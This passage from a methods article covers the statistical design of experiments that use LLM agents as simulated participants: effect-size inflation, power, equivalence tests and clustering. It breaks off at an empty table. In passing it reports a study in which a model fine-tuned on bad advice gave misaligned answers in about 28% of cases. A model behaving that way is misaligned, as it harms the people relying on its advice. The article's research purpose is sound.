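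Human studies can also have paired designs. In an experiment on fairness that Park and colleagues repeated, each person answered under both conditions, and the human d was 0.37. They calculate from d_z that such a study needs 45 people in total. A between-person study with the same d would need about 115 people in each group. If the reported d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, the sample of 45 implies a correlation of about 0.6 between a person's two answers.

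A researcher who takes an effect size from a paper needs to know whether it is d or d_z. In a paired study, d_z equals t / √n, where t is the test statistic and n is the number of pairs. Converting d_z to d requires the correlation between the paired scores, which many papers omit. Raw mean differences need no conversion, because paired and unpaired designs estimate the same average difference as long as seeing both conditions doesn't change how people respond.

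### How far simulated effects miss the human ones

The first version of *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) describes 154 psychology and management experiments repeated with GPT-4 in place of the human participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect. It also produced significant results for 72% of the effects that had been null in the original studies.

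A 2025 revision covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models' effects were two to three times as large as the human ones on Fisher's z scale, a transformation of the correlation coefficient. That scale is standardised too, so smaller variance in the models' responses probably explains part of the gap. Cui and colleagues note that some of the unexpected significant results could reflect less noisy data. All three models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

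Even in studies where the simulated effects were the wrong size, they tended to be larger where the human effects were larger. Hullman and colleagues describe two large collections of experiments, including the one by Cui and colleagues, in which the correlations between simulated and human effects were about 0.5 and 0.85. However, correlation doesn't measure differences in scale, so it could be perfect even if every simulated effect were five times too large.

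The November 2026 results from Park and colleagues show how such errors would affect a power analysis. The table gives the effects in people and in the interview-based simulations, with the number of participants per condition needed to detect each effect with 80% power.

| Experiment | d, people | Participants needed | d, simulations | Participants implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and blame | 0.41 | 94 | 0.93 | 20 |
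| Fairness (total, paired) | 0.37 | 45 | 2.84 | 4 |
| Intervening in a conflict | 0.90 | 21 | 4.70 | 3 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 145 | 1.73 | 7 |
| Dehumanisation and harm | 0.04 | 10,075 | −0.06 | 4,194 |

Without the dehumanisation experiment, where the human effect was close to zero, the simulations imply sample sizes of 3 to 20 participants, while the human effects require 21 to 145. The experiment on intent and blame had the smallest proportional error of the four, but a study with 20 people per condition would still have only about 25% power if the true d were 0.41.

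Park and colleagues also tested whether the simulated and human values of d were equivalent to within 0.2. None of their five types of Opus 5.5 simulation passed in any of the five experiments. The GPT-4o interview simulations passed only in the dehumanisation experiment, where d was 0.09, compared with 0.04 in people.

In that experiment, the Opus 5.5 interview simulations may have failed the equivalence test only because the estimates were too imprecise. Their effect differed from the human one by 0.10, which is inside the ±0.2 margin, but the test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fit inside it. With about 1,050 people and as many simulations, the difference between the two values of d has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so the observed difference needed to be below about 0.06. In the other four experiments, the interview simulations differed from the human effects by 0.5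 or more, which imprecision cannot explain.

The smaller standard deviation in the simulations accounts for only part of the inflation in d. The ratio of a simulated d to a human d is the ratio of their raw differences multiplied by the ratio of the human standard deviation to the simulated one. These two factors add on a log scale, so each has a share of the inflation. In the simulations that used interviews, surveys or both, the smaller standard deviation accounted for 36% to 38%. If d is five times too large, a 37% share means that the smaller standard deviation inflates d by a factor of about 1.8 and the larger raw difference by about 2.8. Dividing the simulated raw difference by the human standard deviation would remove the first factor but leave d almost three times too large.

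Fine-tuning a smaller open model on other participants' answers to the same experiments brought the median ratio down to 1.0, but one effect was twice its human size and another disappeared. The method also needs human results from the experiment whose effect the researcher wants to know.

### When models understate effects

Inflation is common but not universal. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried a credibility label from an AI system. The label's partial eta squared (roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variance that the treatment accounts for) was 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2, 0.001 for Google's small Gemma 2 and 0.168 for Meta's even smaller Llama 3.2. Eta squared grows with the square of the effect, so Llama's value, 56 times the human one,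 corresponds to a d about eight times as large.

In the same experiment, people rated headlines from their own political side about 0.50 points higher than headlines from the opposing side, on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and about zero for Llama. So Llama greatly exaggerated one effect and missed another.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) provides the clearest case of understatement. The three Spotify researchers used the Upworthy Research Archive, which holds thousands of tests in which a news site showed readers different headlines and recorded how many clicked. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's click rate. The differences between its predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect. Spotify's August 2026 post about the work, *When Can LLMs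 Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, describes the error as systematic, so more predictions would not remove it.

This comparison used raw click rates, so response variance cannot explain the gap. The task also differed from the simulations by Park and colleagues because the model predicted the behaviour of a typical reader instead of simulating individual participants, and cautious forecasts may be close together. The result comes from one model and one kind of treatment, but it shows that a simulated effect cannot be assumed to be an upper limit on the human one.

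Persson and colleagues calibrated the forecasts, using past experiments to learn what human outcome goes with each model prediction. A straight-line calibration still missed the human effect by 3.8 standard errors, while two more flexible methods came within sampling error of it.

Calibration works under two conditions. The model's prediction must capture everything about the treatment that affects people's behaviour, and the relationship between predictions and behaviour must be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Researchers can test the first condition on past data, but they need human results to confirm either one for a new treatment.

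Random variation in the model's answers is another problem, because it makes a calibrated effect too small. In the simplest linear case, if a single answer's random variance equals the variance of the underlying signal, calibrating on one answer per person recovers only half of the effect. Averaging ten answers per person recovers about 91%.

### Planning a human study with simulated participants

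The evidence is against using simulated participants to choose the sample size for a human study. If the simulated effect is five times too large, the sample will be 25 times too small. Park and colleagues also warn that power analyses based on inflated simulated effects will lead to too few participants. If the simulated effect is 39% of its true size, the sample will be about 6.6 times too large, which wastes money but still gives a clear answer. The researcher usually cannot know in advance whether the simulated effect will be too large or too small.

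Dividing every simulated effect by the same number doesn't solve the problem, because the overstatement varies between experiments. The interview simulations by Park and colleagues overstated the four clear effects by factors between 2.3 and 7.7, with a median of 5.2 across all five experiments. Dividing by 5.2 would reduce the simulated effect for intent and blame to a d of 0.18, which requires about 490 people per condition, although 94 would be enough. For the fairness experiment, the same correction would still give less than half the necessary sample. Calibrating the model on past human experiments is more defensible, but anyone with enough similar experiments to do this can usually estimate a plausible effect directly from them.

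The simulated standard deviation is no more reliable than the simulated effect. The required sample size is proportional to the variance, so a planner who used the right raw effect from human research but a standard deviation only 0.43 times the human one would recruit less than a fifth of the people needed. Both numbers should come from human data, with a small human pilot to estimate the standard deviation if no earlier study reports it.

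Simulated participants can still be useful before and during a human study. Spotify suggests using model predictions to filter out weak ideas, but simulations can also produce false effects. In the dehumanisation experiment, the demographic simulations produced a significant effect (d = 0.23), while people showed almost none.

Spotify also suggests using the predictions as a covariate, a variable that the analysis adjusts for. If the researcher records a prediction for each person before the treatment, and the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the actual responses, adjusting for them removes 25% of the unexplained variance and reduces the required sample by about the same proportion. Poor predictions would reduce the sample only slightly, but they would not bias the result in a reasonably large randomised study, because the estimate still comes from people's actual responses.

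## Writing the null and alternative hypotheses

Once the agent's effect and the human benchmark are on the same scale, a researcher can test at least five hypotheses about them. The tests support different claims and need different amounts of data, so the researcher must choose between them before calculating power. In the table, A and H are the true effects on the agent and on people, a and h are their estimates, c is a fixed number and δ is the margin. All five tests have a false positive rate of 5%.

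| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative | Rejects the null when | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent against zero | A = 0 | A ≠ 0 | a is more than 1.96 SE_agent from 0 | The agent responds |
| Agent against a fixed value | A = c | A ≠ c | a is more than 1.96 SE_agent from c | The agent's effect is not c |
| Agent against people | A = H | A ≠ H | a − h is more than 1.96 SE_diff from 0 | The two effects differ |
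| Minimum effect | A − H ≤ δ | A − H > δ | a − h is more than 1.645 SE_diff above δ | The agent's effect is larger by more than δ |
| Equivalence | A − H ≤ −δ or A − H ≥ δ | −δ < A − H < δ | a − h is more than 1.645 SE_diff inside both limits | The effects differ by less than δ |

The last three tests use the standard error of the difference between the two estimates. If the estimates are independent, their variances add:

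SE_diff = √(SE_agent² + SE_human²)

Suppose a treatment shifts people's answers by 0.20 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, which takes about 800 people per condition. The agent's answers shift by 0.30 human standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04, and the researcher has fixed a margin of 0.15. The standard error of the difference between the two shifts, SE_diff, is then √(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.064.

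The agent's effect is 7.5 standard errors from zero, so the agent clearly responds. It is also 2.5 standard errors from 0.20, so the second test rejects the hypothesis that the agent's effect is exactly 0.20. But the gap of 0.10 between the agent and people is not significant, because it is only 1.56 times SE_diff. The minimum-effect test does not reject its null hypothesis either, because the observed gap is smaller than the margin. The equivalence test also fails, because the gap is only 0.05 below the upper limit and would have to be at least 1.645 × 0.064 = 0.105 below it. These data leave open whether the agent is more responsive than people or about equally responsive.

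### Treating the human effect as a known number

The second test was significant and the third was not because the second ignores the sampling error in the human estimate. If the agent and people had the same true effect, a researcher who used h as the fixed value would get a false positive 22% of the time with these standard errors. Running the agent sixteen times as often would reduce SE_agent to 0.01 but raise the false positive rate to 70%, because the test would then mostly detect the error in the human estimate.

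A fixed value is appropriate when it comes from theory or a decision rule, such as the 30% herding rate that Yee and Koh took as the rational level. It is also a fair approximation when SE_human is much smaller than SE_agent, but this is rare because agent runs cost less than human participants.

### A non-significant difference is not a match

Researchers often read a non-significant difference as agreement. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Daniël Lakens, illustrates the mistake with a study of fatigue in which 15 people per condition rated their mood. The means differed by 0.32 points (p = 0.42), and a researcher might report that mood did not differ. But the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.99 to 0.35, so the study could not exclude a difference of half a point or more, which the researchers in the example considered meaningful. With 200 people per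 condition and the same means, the interval would run from −0.50 to −0.14. The effect would then be significantly different from zero and also, just barely, significantly smaller than half a point.

A researcher who mistakenly counts non-significant differences between agent and human effects as matches would find more matches by using smaller human studies. Suppose the agent's effect is truly 0.20 standard deviations larger than the human one, and the human study had 50 people per condition. Even with unlimited agent runs, the difference would be non-significant 83% of the time.

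Comparing only the sign and significance of the human and simulated effects has a similar weakness. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o and classified each human and simulated effect as positive, negative or non-significant. The classifications matched in all three experiments on individuals, and the effects had the same sign in five of six comparisons between groups. These comparisons are useful for choosing treatments worth testing on people, which is their purpose. But two positive effects can differ tenfold in size, and two non-significant effects may only mean that both samples were small. Zhu and colleagues report shared non-significant results separately for this reason.

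### Equivalence and minimum-effect tests

An equivalence test makes a difference of at least δ in either direction the null hypothesis, so the researcher needs evidence to claim a match. The usual version, two one-sided tests, came from pharmaceutical research. The first has the null hypothesis that the difference is −δ or less, and the second that it is δ or more. The researcher can claim equivalence only if both are rejected, so the two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. Campbell (2022) explains in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression* that this procedure is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test uses a 5% false positive rate.

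For planning, the rule is easiest to use in one line. The effects are equivalent when

|a − h| + 1.645 × SE_diff < δ

If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires a margin of at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 times SE_diff. A true difference closer to the margin requires more data. Lakens calculates that 90% power for a margin of ±0.5 standard deviations needs 88 people per group if the true difference is zero and 109 if it is 0.1. Assuming a difference of zero is optimistic for language models, whose effects are often several times larger or smaller than human effects.

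Passing the test supports the claim that the effects differ by less than δ, so the margin δ belongs in any sentence that reports the result. Equivalence within 0.1 standard deviations is a much stronger finding than equivalence within 0.9.

A minimum-effect test supports the opposite claim, that the difference is large enough to matter. It is useful with agents because thousands of runs can make a trivial effect significant, but it needs more data than a test against zero. If the true difference is 0.30 and the margin is 0.10, the test has to detect the remaining 0.20, which takes (0.30 / 0.20)² = 2.25 times as much data from both the agent and people. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025) reviewed studies that used these tests and found that many did not account for them in their power analyses.

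A researcher can plan to run both tests with the same margin. With enough data, one of them will reject unless the true difference is very close to the margin. Simulation makes this plan easy to evaluate because each simulated dataset gives one confidence interval. The program counts how often the interval lies entirely inside the margin, lies entirely beyond it, or crosses it. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes a similar confidence-interval approach for both tests.

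### The limit set by the human data

More runs reduce SE_agent but leave SE_human unchanged, so SE_diff can never fall below SE_human. In the example at the start of this section, 0.064 can fall to 0.05 and no further. Even if the two estimates were identical, an equivalence test could pass only with a margin above

precision floor = 1.645 × SE_human

The term comes from Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, which also converts the floor into a sample size. With n people in each of two groups, SE_human is √(2/n) standard deviations, so the floor is below δ only if

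n > 2 × (1.645 / δ)²

That is about 540 people per group for a margin of ±0.10 standard deviations and 136 for ±0.20.

Passing the test with these samples is possible but very unlikely. With 540 people per group, a margin of ±0.10 and unlimited runs, the agent's estimate would have to equal the human estimate almost exactly. For 80% power when the effects truly match, the margin must be 2.93 times SE_human rather than 1.645 times. This requires about 1,710 people per group for a margin of ±0.10 and 430 for ±0.20. The test for a difference is also limited, and can reach 80% power only for differences of at least 2.80 × SE_human. The table shows these limits in standard deviations, assuming unlimited runs.

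| People per group | SE_human | Precision floor | Smallest difference with 80% power | Smallest margin with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 136 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 430 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 540 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1,710 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Experiments on groups reach the limit sooner, because each group counts as one observation. Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment in which five people pool facts to make a decision, with or without a language model as facilitator. The human study had 70 groups per condition, and the facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned in discussion by 2.9 (standard error 0.81). The precision floor is 1.33 facts, almost half the effect.

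With Claude Sonnet 5.5 playing the group members, the facilitator added 1.02 facts, which was 1.88 fewer than with people (95% interval 0.21 to 3.55 fewer). Running unlimited simulated groups would reduce the margin of error only from 1.67 facts to 1.59, because most of the uncertainty came from the 140 human groups.

The floor applies when the agent's estimate is independent of the human one. If each persona copies a particular participant's answers from before the treatment, the errors in the two estimates may be correlated. A positive correlation reduces SE_diff, possibly below SE_human, and the analysis must then estimate both effects together. If the estimates are independent, the only way to lower the floor is to recruit more people or pool comparable human studies.

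### Choosing the alternative

For the test against zero, the effect to plan for is the human effect or a cautious estimate of it. For the test of a difference, it should be the smallest difference that would change the conclusion.

Suppose the human effect is 0.20 and the researcher wants to know whether the agent is at least twice as responsive. The alternative is a difference of 0.20, and 80% power requires an SE_diff of 0.20 / 2.80 = 0.071. With an SE_human of 0.05, SE_agent must be about 0.051, which takes roughly 770 independent runs per condition if the agent's answers vary as much as people's. If SE_human were 0.08, as in a study with about 310 people per group, it would already exceed 0.071, and no number of agent runs would give 80% power.

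The difference seen in a pilot is a poor choice for the alternative hypothesis, for the same reason that a published effect is. In a post on Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn calculates that even if every original study had 80% power, one in five replications designed to have 80% power based on the observed effect would actually have less than 50%.

### Choosing the margin

The best margin depends on the researcher's intended use. Lakens describes several ways to find the smallest effect of interest. One is to ask people what they notice. In a study with a five-point mood scale, people who said their mood had changed "a little" had moved by just under 0.3 points on average. Another is to weigh costs against benefits. An analysis of training for drivers over 75 found the training was worth its price if it cut the risk of a collision by at least 25%.

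The same reasoning works for agents. Suppose a shop would add a label if it raised people's purchases by at least 3 percentage points, and it expects an effect of about 9 points. An agent's estimate of the effect could be off by up to 6 points without changing the decision. If the expected effect were 4 points, the margin would have to be below 1 point, and few human benchmarks are precise enough to test a margin that small.

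When no decision suggests a margin, researchers can use a fraction or multiple of the human effect, such as requiring the agent's effect to be between half and one and a half times the human one. This rule is easy to interpret, but the limits are calculated from the human estimate, so treating them as fixed ignores its sampling error. Researchers should instead test whether A − 0.5H > 0 and A − 1.5H < 0. The standard error of the second combination is √(SE_agent² + 1.5² × SE_human²), which is larger than SE_diff. Even with unlimited runs, an agent whose estimate equals the human estimate can pass both tests only if the human effect is at least 4.9 standard errors from zero, whereas a barely significant effect is only about two.

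Campbell points out that a hypothesis must be about unknown true values, so calculating the margin from the observed data invalidates the test. This applies even to a margin of half the observed standard deviation, although the resulting error is usually small. To avoid the problem, researchers can test the standardised effect with a method that allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation, or fix the margin in raw units, as Lakens recommends.

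Taking a margin from the data can make a test unreliable. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini could replace one person in a group of annotators without changing how well the group agreed. They set the margin as a fraction of the difference in agreement between two groups of people. On statements by politicians, the margin averaged 0.034, with a standard deviation of 0.030 across ten repetitions, so whether the model passed depended heavily on chance variation in the margin.

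The analysis also treated the number of bootstrap samples (artificial datasets made by resampling the real one) as its sample size. On movie ratings, where the model passed, the p-values tended to fall as the number of bootstrap samples rose, even though resampling adds no information about the annotators.

If researchers did not set an equivalence margin in advance, they can still report the smallest margin at which the data would have passed an equivalence test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and uses them to rule out effects at least that large, without declaring equivalence. One of its replications, with 33 observations, gave an estimate of −0.08 standard deviations and a bound of ±0.43. The paper treats that result as inconclusive, although the estimate is close to zero.

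### Small telescopes

Simonsohn's *Small Telescopes* (2015) proposes a rule for replications that needs only the sample size of the original study. It defines a small effect as one that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If a replication shows that the true effect is smaller than that, the effect may still exist, but the original study was too small to have provided good evidence for it.

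The threshold is about 1.53 standard errors of the original study, which is a d of 0.40 for a study with 30 people in each of two groups. In Simonsohn's example, an original study of that size found a d of 0.53. A replication with 47 people could exclude neither zero nor 0.40, so it was inconclusive. A much larger replication excluded 0.40. If the true effect is zero, a replication with 2.5 times the original sample has about 80% power to exclude the threshold.

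A researcher can treat an agent experiment as the replication and test whether the agent's effect is below the threshold. The threshold depends only on the human sample size, so adding agent runs increases the test's power. A significant result means that the agent's effect is too small for the human study to have detected reliably. It does not show that the agent differs from people, because the true human effect may be just as small.

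The rule cannot be used to set the margin for an equivalence test. It gives a margin of 1.53 standard errors, which is below the precision floor of 1.645, so an independent comparison could never pass. A related rule sets the margin at the smallest estimate that would have been significant in the human study, which is 1.96 standard errors. With that margin, the test would pass only about 25% of the time, even with unlimited agent runs and identical true effects in agents and humans.

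### When an agent that never responds passes

A margin can also be so wide that an agent would pass without responding to the treatment at all. Shao and colleagues consider a prediction of exactly zero, which has no sampling error. It differs from the human estimate by |h|, with a standard error of SE_human, so it passes the equivalence test whenever

|h| + 1.645 × SE_human < δ

This calculation requires only the human data and the margin, so a researcher can do it before running the agent. In the opening example, the left-hand side is 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28. With a margin of 0.30, a prediction of zero would pass, so passing would not be evidence that the agent responds. Useful margins lie between 0.08, the precision floor below which no independent comparison can pass, and 0.28, above which a prediction of zero passes.

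Shao and colleagues applied the check to the archive from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The archive contains 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants, and GPT-4's predictions of the results. GPT-4 predicted the effects about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did, but it systematically overestimated effect sizes.

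The reanalysis covered 156 between-condition contrasts for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the human effects at 0.81, and 58 of the predictions passed an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.20 standard deviations. But a prediction of zero passed on 72 contrasts, including 42 of the 58 on which GPT-4 passed. Counting passes would therefore rank GPT-4 below a model that always predicts no effect.

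The other 16 passes are the evidence that GPT-4 responds to the treatments, because a prediction of zero failed on those contrasts. A model that didn't respond to the treatments but had GPT-4's level of random noise would produce only 1.58 such results on average. It would also pass 61.4 tests in total, slightly more than GPT-4 did.

Agreement on statistical significance has a high baseline too. Since 93 of the 156 human results were non-significant, predicting zero effect for every contrast would agree with the human results 60% of the time. GPT-4 agreed on 91 or 110 contrasts, depending on how the analysis calculated standard errors.

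The reanalysis was exploratory, because Shao and colleagues added it after seeing the results of their own experiment. They took the margin from the convention that 0.20 is a small effect. Under alternative versions of the analysis, GPT-4 had between 10 and 22 passes that a prediction of zero could not match, and fewer than two were expected from a model with no response. The evidence that GPT-4 responded therefore holds across these versions, but it depends on using a fixed margin. If the researchers had been free to pick a margin for each contrast after seeing the predictions, a model with no response would have been expected to succeed on 48.9 contrasts, compared with 63 for GPT-4.

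Random noise creates a further problem when a prediction of zero only just fails. In one example from the paper, the human effect is 0.118 with a standard error of 0.05, so a prediction of zero narrowly fails at a margin of 0.20. An agent with no true response and a standard error of 0.01 would land slightly on the right side of zero, and pass, in 43% of repetitions. To keep that probability at 5% or less, the margin must be no larger than

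|h| + 1.645 × (SE_diff − SE_agent)

which is 0.185 in this case. A researcher who prefers the wider margin can report the test of the agent's effect against zero alongside the equivalence test.

### An audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5

Shao and colleagues also simulated two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. One had 4,003 American participants, and the other had 3,361 participants in 11 countries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered as each participant in both conditions, using that person's answers from before the treatment. The researchers preregistered a margin of ±0.10 standard deviations and applied it to four results about people's intentions. Two were average effects, and two measured how the effect varied with people's earlier misperceptions.

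Sonnet passed on three of the four. A prediction of zero would have passed on all four, because the messages barely changed what people intended to do. In the American experiment, the human effect was 0.007 with a standard error of 0.028, so a prediction of zero passes with any margin above 0.053. Two other models, Qwen and Gemma, also passed there with small effects in the wrong direction. The human estimates were public when the team registered the margin, so it could have known in advance that passing would be little evidence of whether the model responds.

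The American message did change what people believed about others. On an index of six such beliefs, the human effect was 0.351 standard deviations and Sonnet's was 0.065. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.337 to −0.237, so Sonnet's effect was smaller than the human one by clearly more than the margin, which a researcher who looked only at intentions would have missed.

The registered plan included a control test of whether the message raised beliefs more among participants who had underestimated support more. Sonnet passed in both experiments, with slopes of −0.162 and −0.096, against −0.182 and −0.081 in people. A prediction of zero fails this test. But the test requires only the right sign, and three other models passed it in the American experiment with slopes no steeper than −0.045.

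The team registered the margin, the equivalence tests on intentions, the control test and the main question, which was whether Sonnet overestimates the human effects. None of the four tests found that it did. The team added the comparison with a prediction of zero after seeing the data. The belief index was registered only as a descriptive outcome. Its gap between 0.065 and 0.351 is too large to be sampling error, but it is one outcome that the team chose to emphasise after inspecting the results. The group experiment with the facilitator was entirely exploratory.

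In planning a new experiment, the size of the human effect relative to the margin matters as much as the number of runs. Shao and colleagues calculate results for an agent that reproduces the human effect perfectly, with small standard errors (0.15δ for people and 0.10δ for the agent, where δ is the margin). The agent almost always passes the equivalence test. But the chance that the agent passes and a prediction of zero fails is only 4.6% if the human effect is half the margin, compared with 95% if it equals the margin. A study meant to show that an agent responds as people do should therefore use a treatment whose effect on people is at least as large as the margin.

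## Deciding what counts as an independent observation

The sample sizes so far have counted independent observations, and a spreadsheet with 1,000 rows may contain far fewer. Suppose a researcher shows an agent the same pair of products in 1,000 fresh sessions, with the same model, wording and settings. The share of sessions in which the agent picks the cued product has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. This standard error describes how much the share would vary if the researcher repeated the same 1,000 sessions, but it doesn't measure how the share would change with another product pair, wording or model, because the data contain only one of each.

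### A thousand runs are not a thousand participants

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin describes sessions with one model as conditionally independent draws from its outputs. Once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the next. But unlike 1,000 people, 1,000 sessions share one set of parameters and one training history, so averaging their answers doesn't remove an error they all make. Lin cites an experiment in which simulated participants failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's guesses to average out close to the truth because people make different mistakes.

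Even conditional independence can fail. If an agent answers 40 questions in one session, its earlier answers stay in the prompt and influence the later ones. Some research software also stores a model's reply and returns it whenever the same query is repeated, so 1,000 runs of that query would provide only one independent observation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends switching off this storage or adding a unique identifier to each prompt.

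Treating related measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication, and it can make an estimate look much more precise than it is. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad advice and collected 2,100 answers to 83 prompts. A judge model rated 27.7% of the answers as misaligned. Nadaf used the prompt as the unit of inference and reported a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%, which is about as wide as 170 independent answers would give. Treating all 2,100 answers as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 25.8% to 29.6%.

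### Which unit supports which claim

Lin's workflow separates three units that researchers often confuse. The unit of observation is one response to one item in one session. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher independently samples or assigns to a condition. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. If a researcher runs each of several models 20 times and averages each model's results, the analysis has one number per model, regardless of how many responses were averaged.

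The table lists the units that an agent experiment might sample, and the population to which each lets a researcher generalise.

| Unit sampled | Population it represents |
|---|---|
| Run | Further sessions with the same model, item and prompt |
| Persona | Other descriptions from the same source, given to the same model |
| Item | Other items written or selected in the same way |
| Prompt wording | Other wordings of the same instructions |
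| Model | Other models of the kind sampled |
| Multi-agent group | Further groups with the same models and rules |

Personas are the closest equivalent to human participants, and a sample of a thousand can show how a model's answers vary across a population of descriptions. But the same model generates all the answers, so checking whether they agree with real people's answers still requires a comparison with human data.

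Items drawn at random from a defined set, such as a shop's catalogue, represent that set. When items are chosen for convenience, there is no particular set they can be taken to represent, and the usual standard error depends on an assumption about how similar the chosen items are to those left out.

Most experiments use a single prompt wording, even though small changes to it can have large effects. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran economic games with twelve open-weight models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose whether to cooperate, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Thousands of runs with the original order would have given a precise estimate of cooperation, but only for that order.

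A group of interacting agents counts as one observation, like the groups in the facilitator experiment. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents met in random pairs and tried to settle on a shared name, so each complete game, with up to 3,000 interactions, gave one observation. The study ran 30 games per model under its standard conditions.

### Does a study need a sample of models?

Lin treats the model as the experimental unit in comparisons between models. A study of four models on 200 items therefore has a sample size of four if its conclusion is about language models in general. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than about five models as descriptive, and suggests that statistically modeling the variation between language models requires roughly 20 or more of them. Tests with few clusters also need special corrections.

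However, many claims concern one named model. A shop deciding whether to deploy a particular agent wants to know how that agent responds to product labels, and testing nine others would not help. When comparing two models, Miller treats the models as fixed and the questions as a sample. Lin likewise advises researchers with very few models to limit their claims to those models and generalise over items instead.

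The two positions therefore conflict only when a study tests a few models and draws a conclusion about all of them. This is risky because models can behave very differently. Bin Tareaf found that average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0% with one model to 100% with several others, and concludes that a result from one model is not evidence about language-model agents in general.

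A claim about named models is usually safer than a claim about models in general, because even a dozen models are rarely a random sample. Seven of Bin Tareaf's twelve models belong to the Qwen family, so they are also related to one another. But a claim about a named model covers only one version, with its settings, at the time of the study, because providers update models without notice.

### The design effect and a common mistake

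Survey researchers describe the information lost to clustering with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. The effective sample size is the total number of observations divided by the design effect.

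Suppose a study runs each of 10 models 100 times, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 48 independent observations. Adding up the variance gives the same result. If the total variance is 1, then 0.2 lies between models and 0.8 between runs of the same model, so the average over all runs has a variance of 0.2/10 + 0.8/1,000 = 0.0208, or about 1/48. With 1,000 runs per model, the effective sample size would still be just under 50.

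Researchers often apply this correction to a treatment effect, where it can be badly wrong. It is right if five of the models get the cue and the other five do not. But in most agent experiments, every model is tested in both conditions. A model that chooses a product unusually often tends to do so with and without the cue, so subtracting one condition's result from the other's removes that tendency.

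If each model has 50 runs per condition and the cue affects every model equally, the estimated effect has a variance of 0.8/500 + 0.8/500 = 0.0032 and a standard error of 0.057 standard deviations. Applying the design effect of 20.8 would give a standard error of 0.288, about five times too large, and a researcher who planned on that figure would think the study severely underpowered.

The important quantity in this design is how much the effect varies between clusters. If the cue's effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 across models, the variance of the estimated effect rises by 0.3²/10 = 0.009 and its standard error becomes 0.110. The ICC of the responses does not measure this variation, because models that behave identically in the control condition can react very differently to a cue.

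The same distinction applies to the statistical model. A mixed-effects model with only a random intercept lets clusters differ in their average response but assumes that the treatment affects all of them equally. In this example, it would give a standard error close to 0.057, when the right value for generalising to other language models is 0.110. Adding a random slope lets the effect vary between clusters too. Lin's sample code has only random intercepts, but a note beside it recommends random slopes when the condition varies within sessions or items.

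Whether to allow for clustering depends on the design and the claim. *GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the decision depends on how researchers sampled the clusters and assigned the treatment, and that correlation within clusters is not enough to decide. If the conclusion concerns only the ten models tested, the variation between them adds no sampling error.

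### The variance of a paired-item experiment

For one named agent, the most useful design is usually to test the agent on every item in both conditions, with and without the cue. Let J be the number of items and R the number of runs per item in each condition. The cue's true effect varies across items with variance τ². Let σ² be the run noise, which is the variance of the difference between one run with the cue and one run without it on the same item.

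Averaging over R runs in each condition reduces the noise in an item's estimated effect to σ²/R. That noise is independent of the item's true effect, so the estimated effects vary between items by τ² + σ²/R. The overall estimate is the average over J independent items, which gives

variance of the estimated effect = (τ² + σ²/R) / J

The researcher calculates one average difference per item and runs a one-sample t-test on the J differences. Lin notes that analyzing such averages gives the same answer as a multilevel model when every cluster has the same number of observations.

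For yes-or-no choices, σ² is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀), averaged over items, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of choosing the product when the cue is present and when it is absent. When both probabilities are near 50%, σ² is about 0.5. The table uses σ² = 0.5 and an average effect of 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points between items. Power comes from the normal approximation.

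| Items | Runs per item and condition | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
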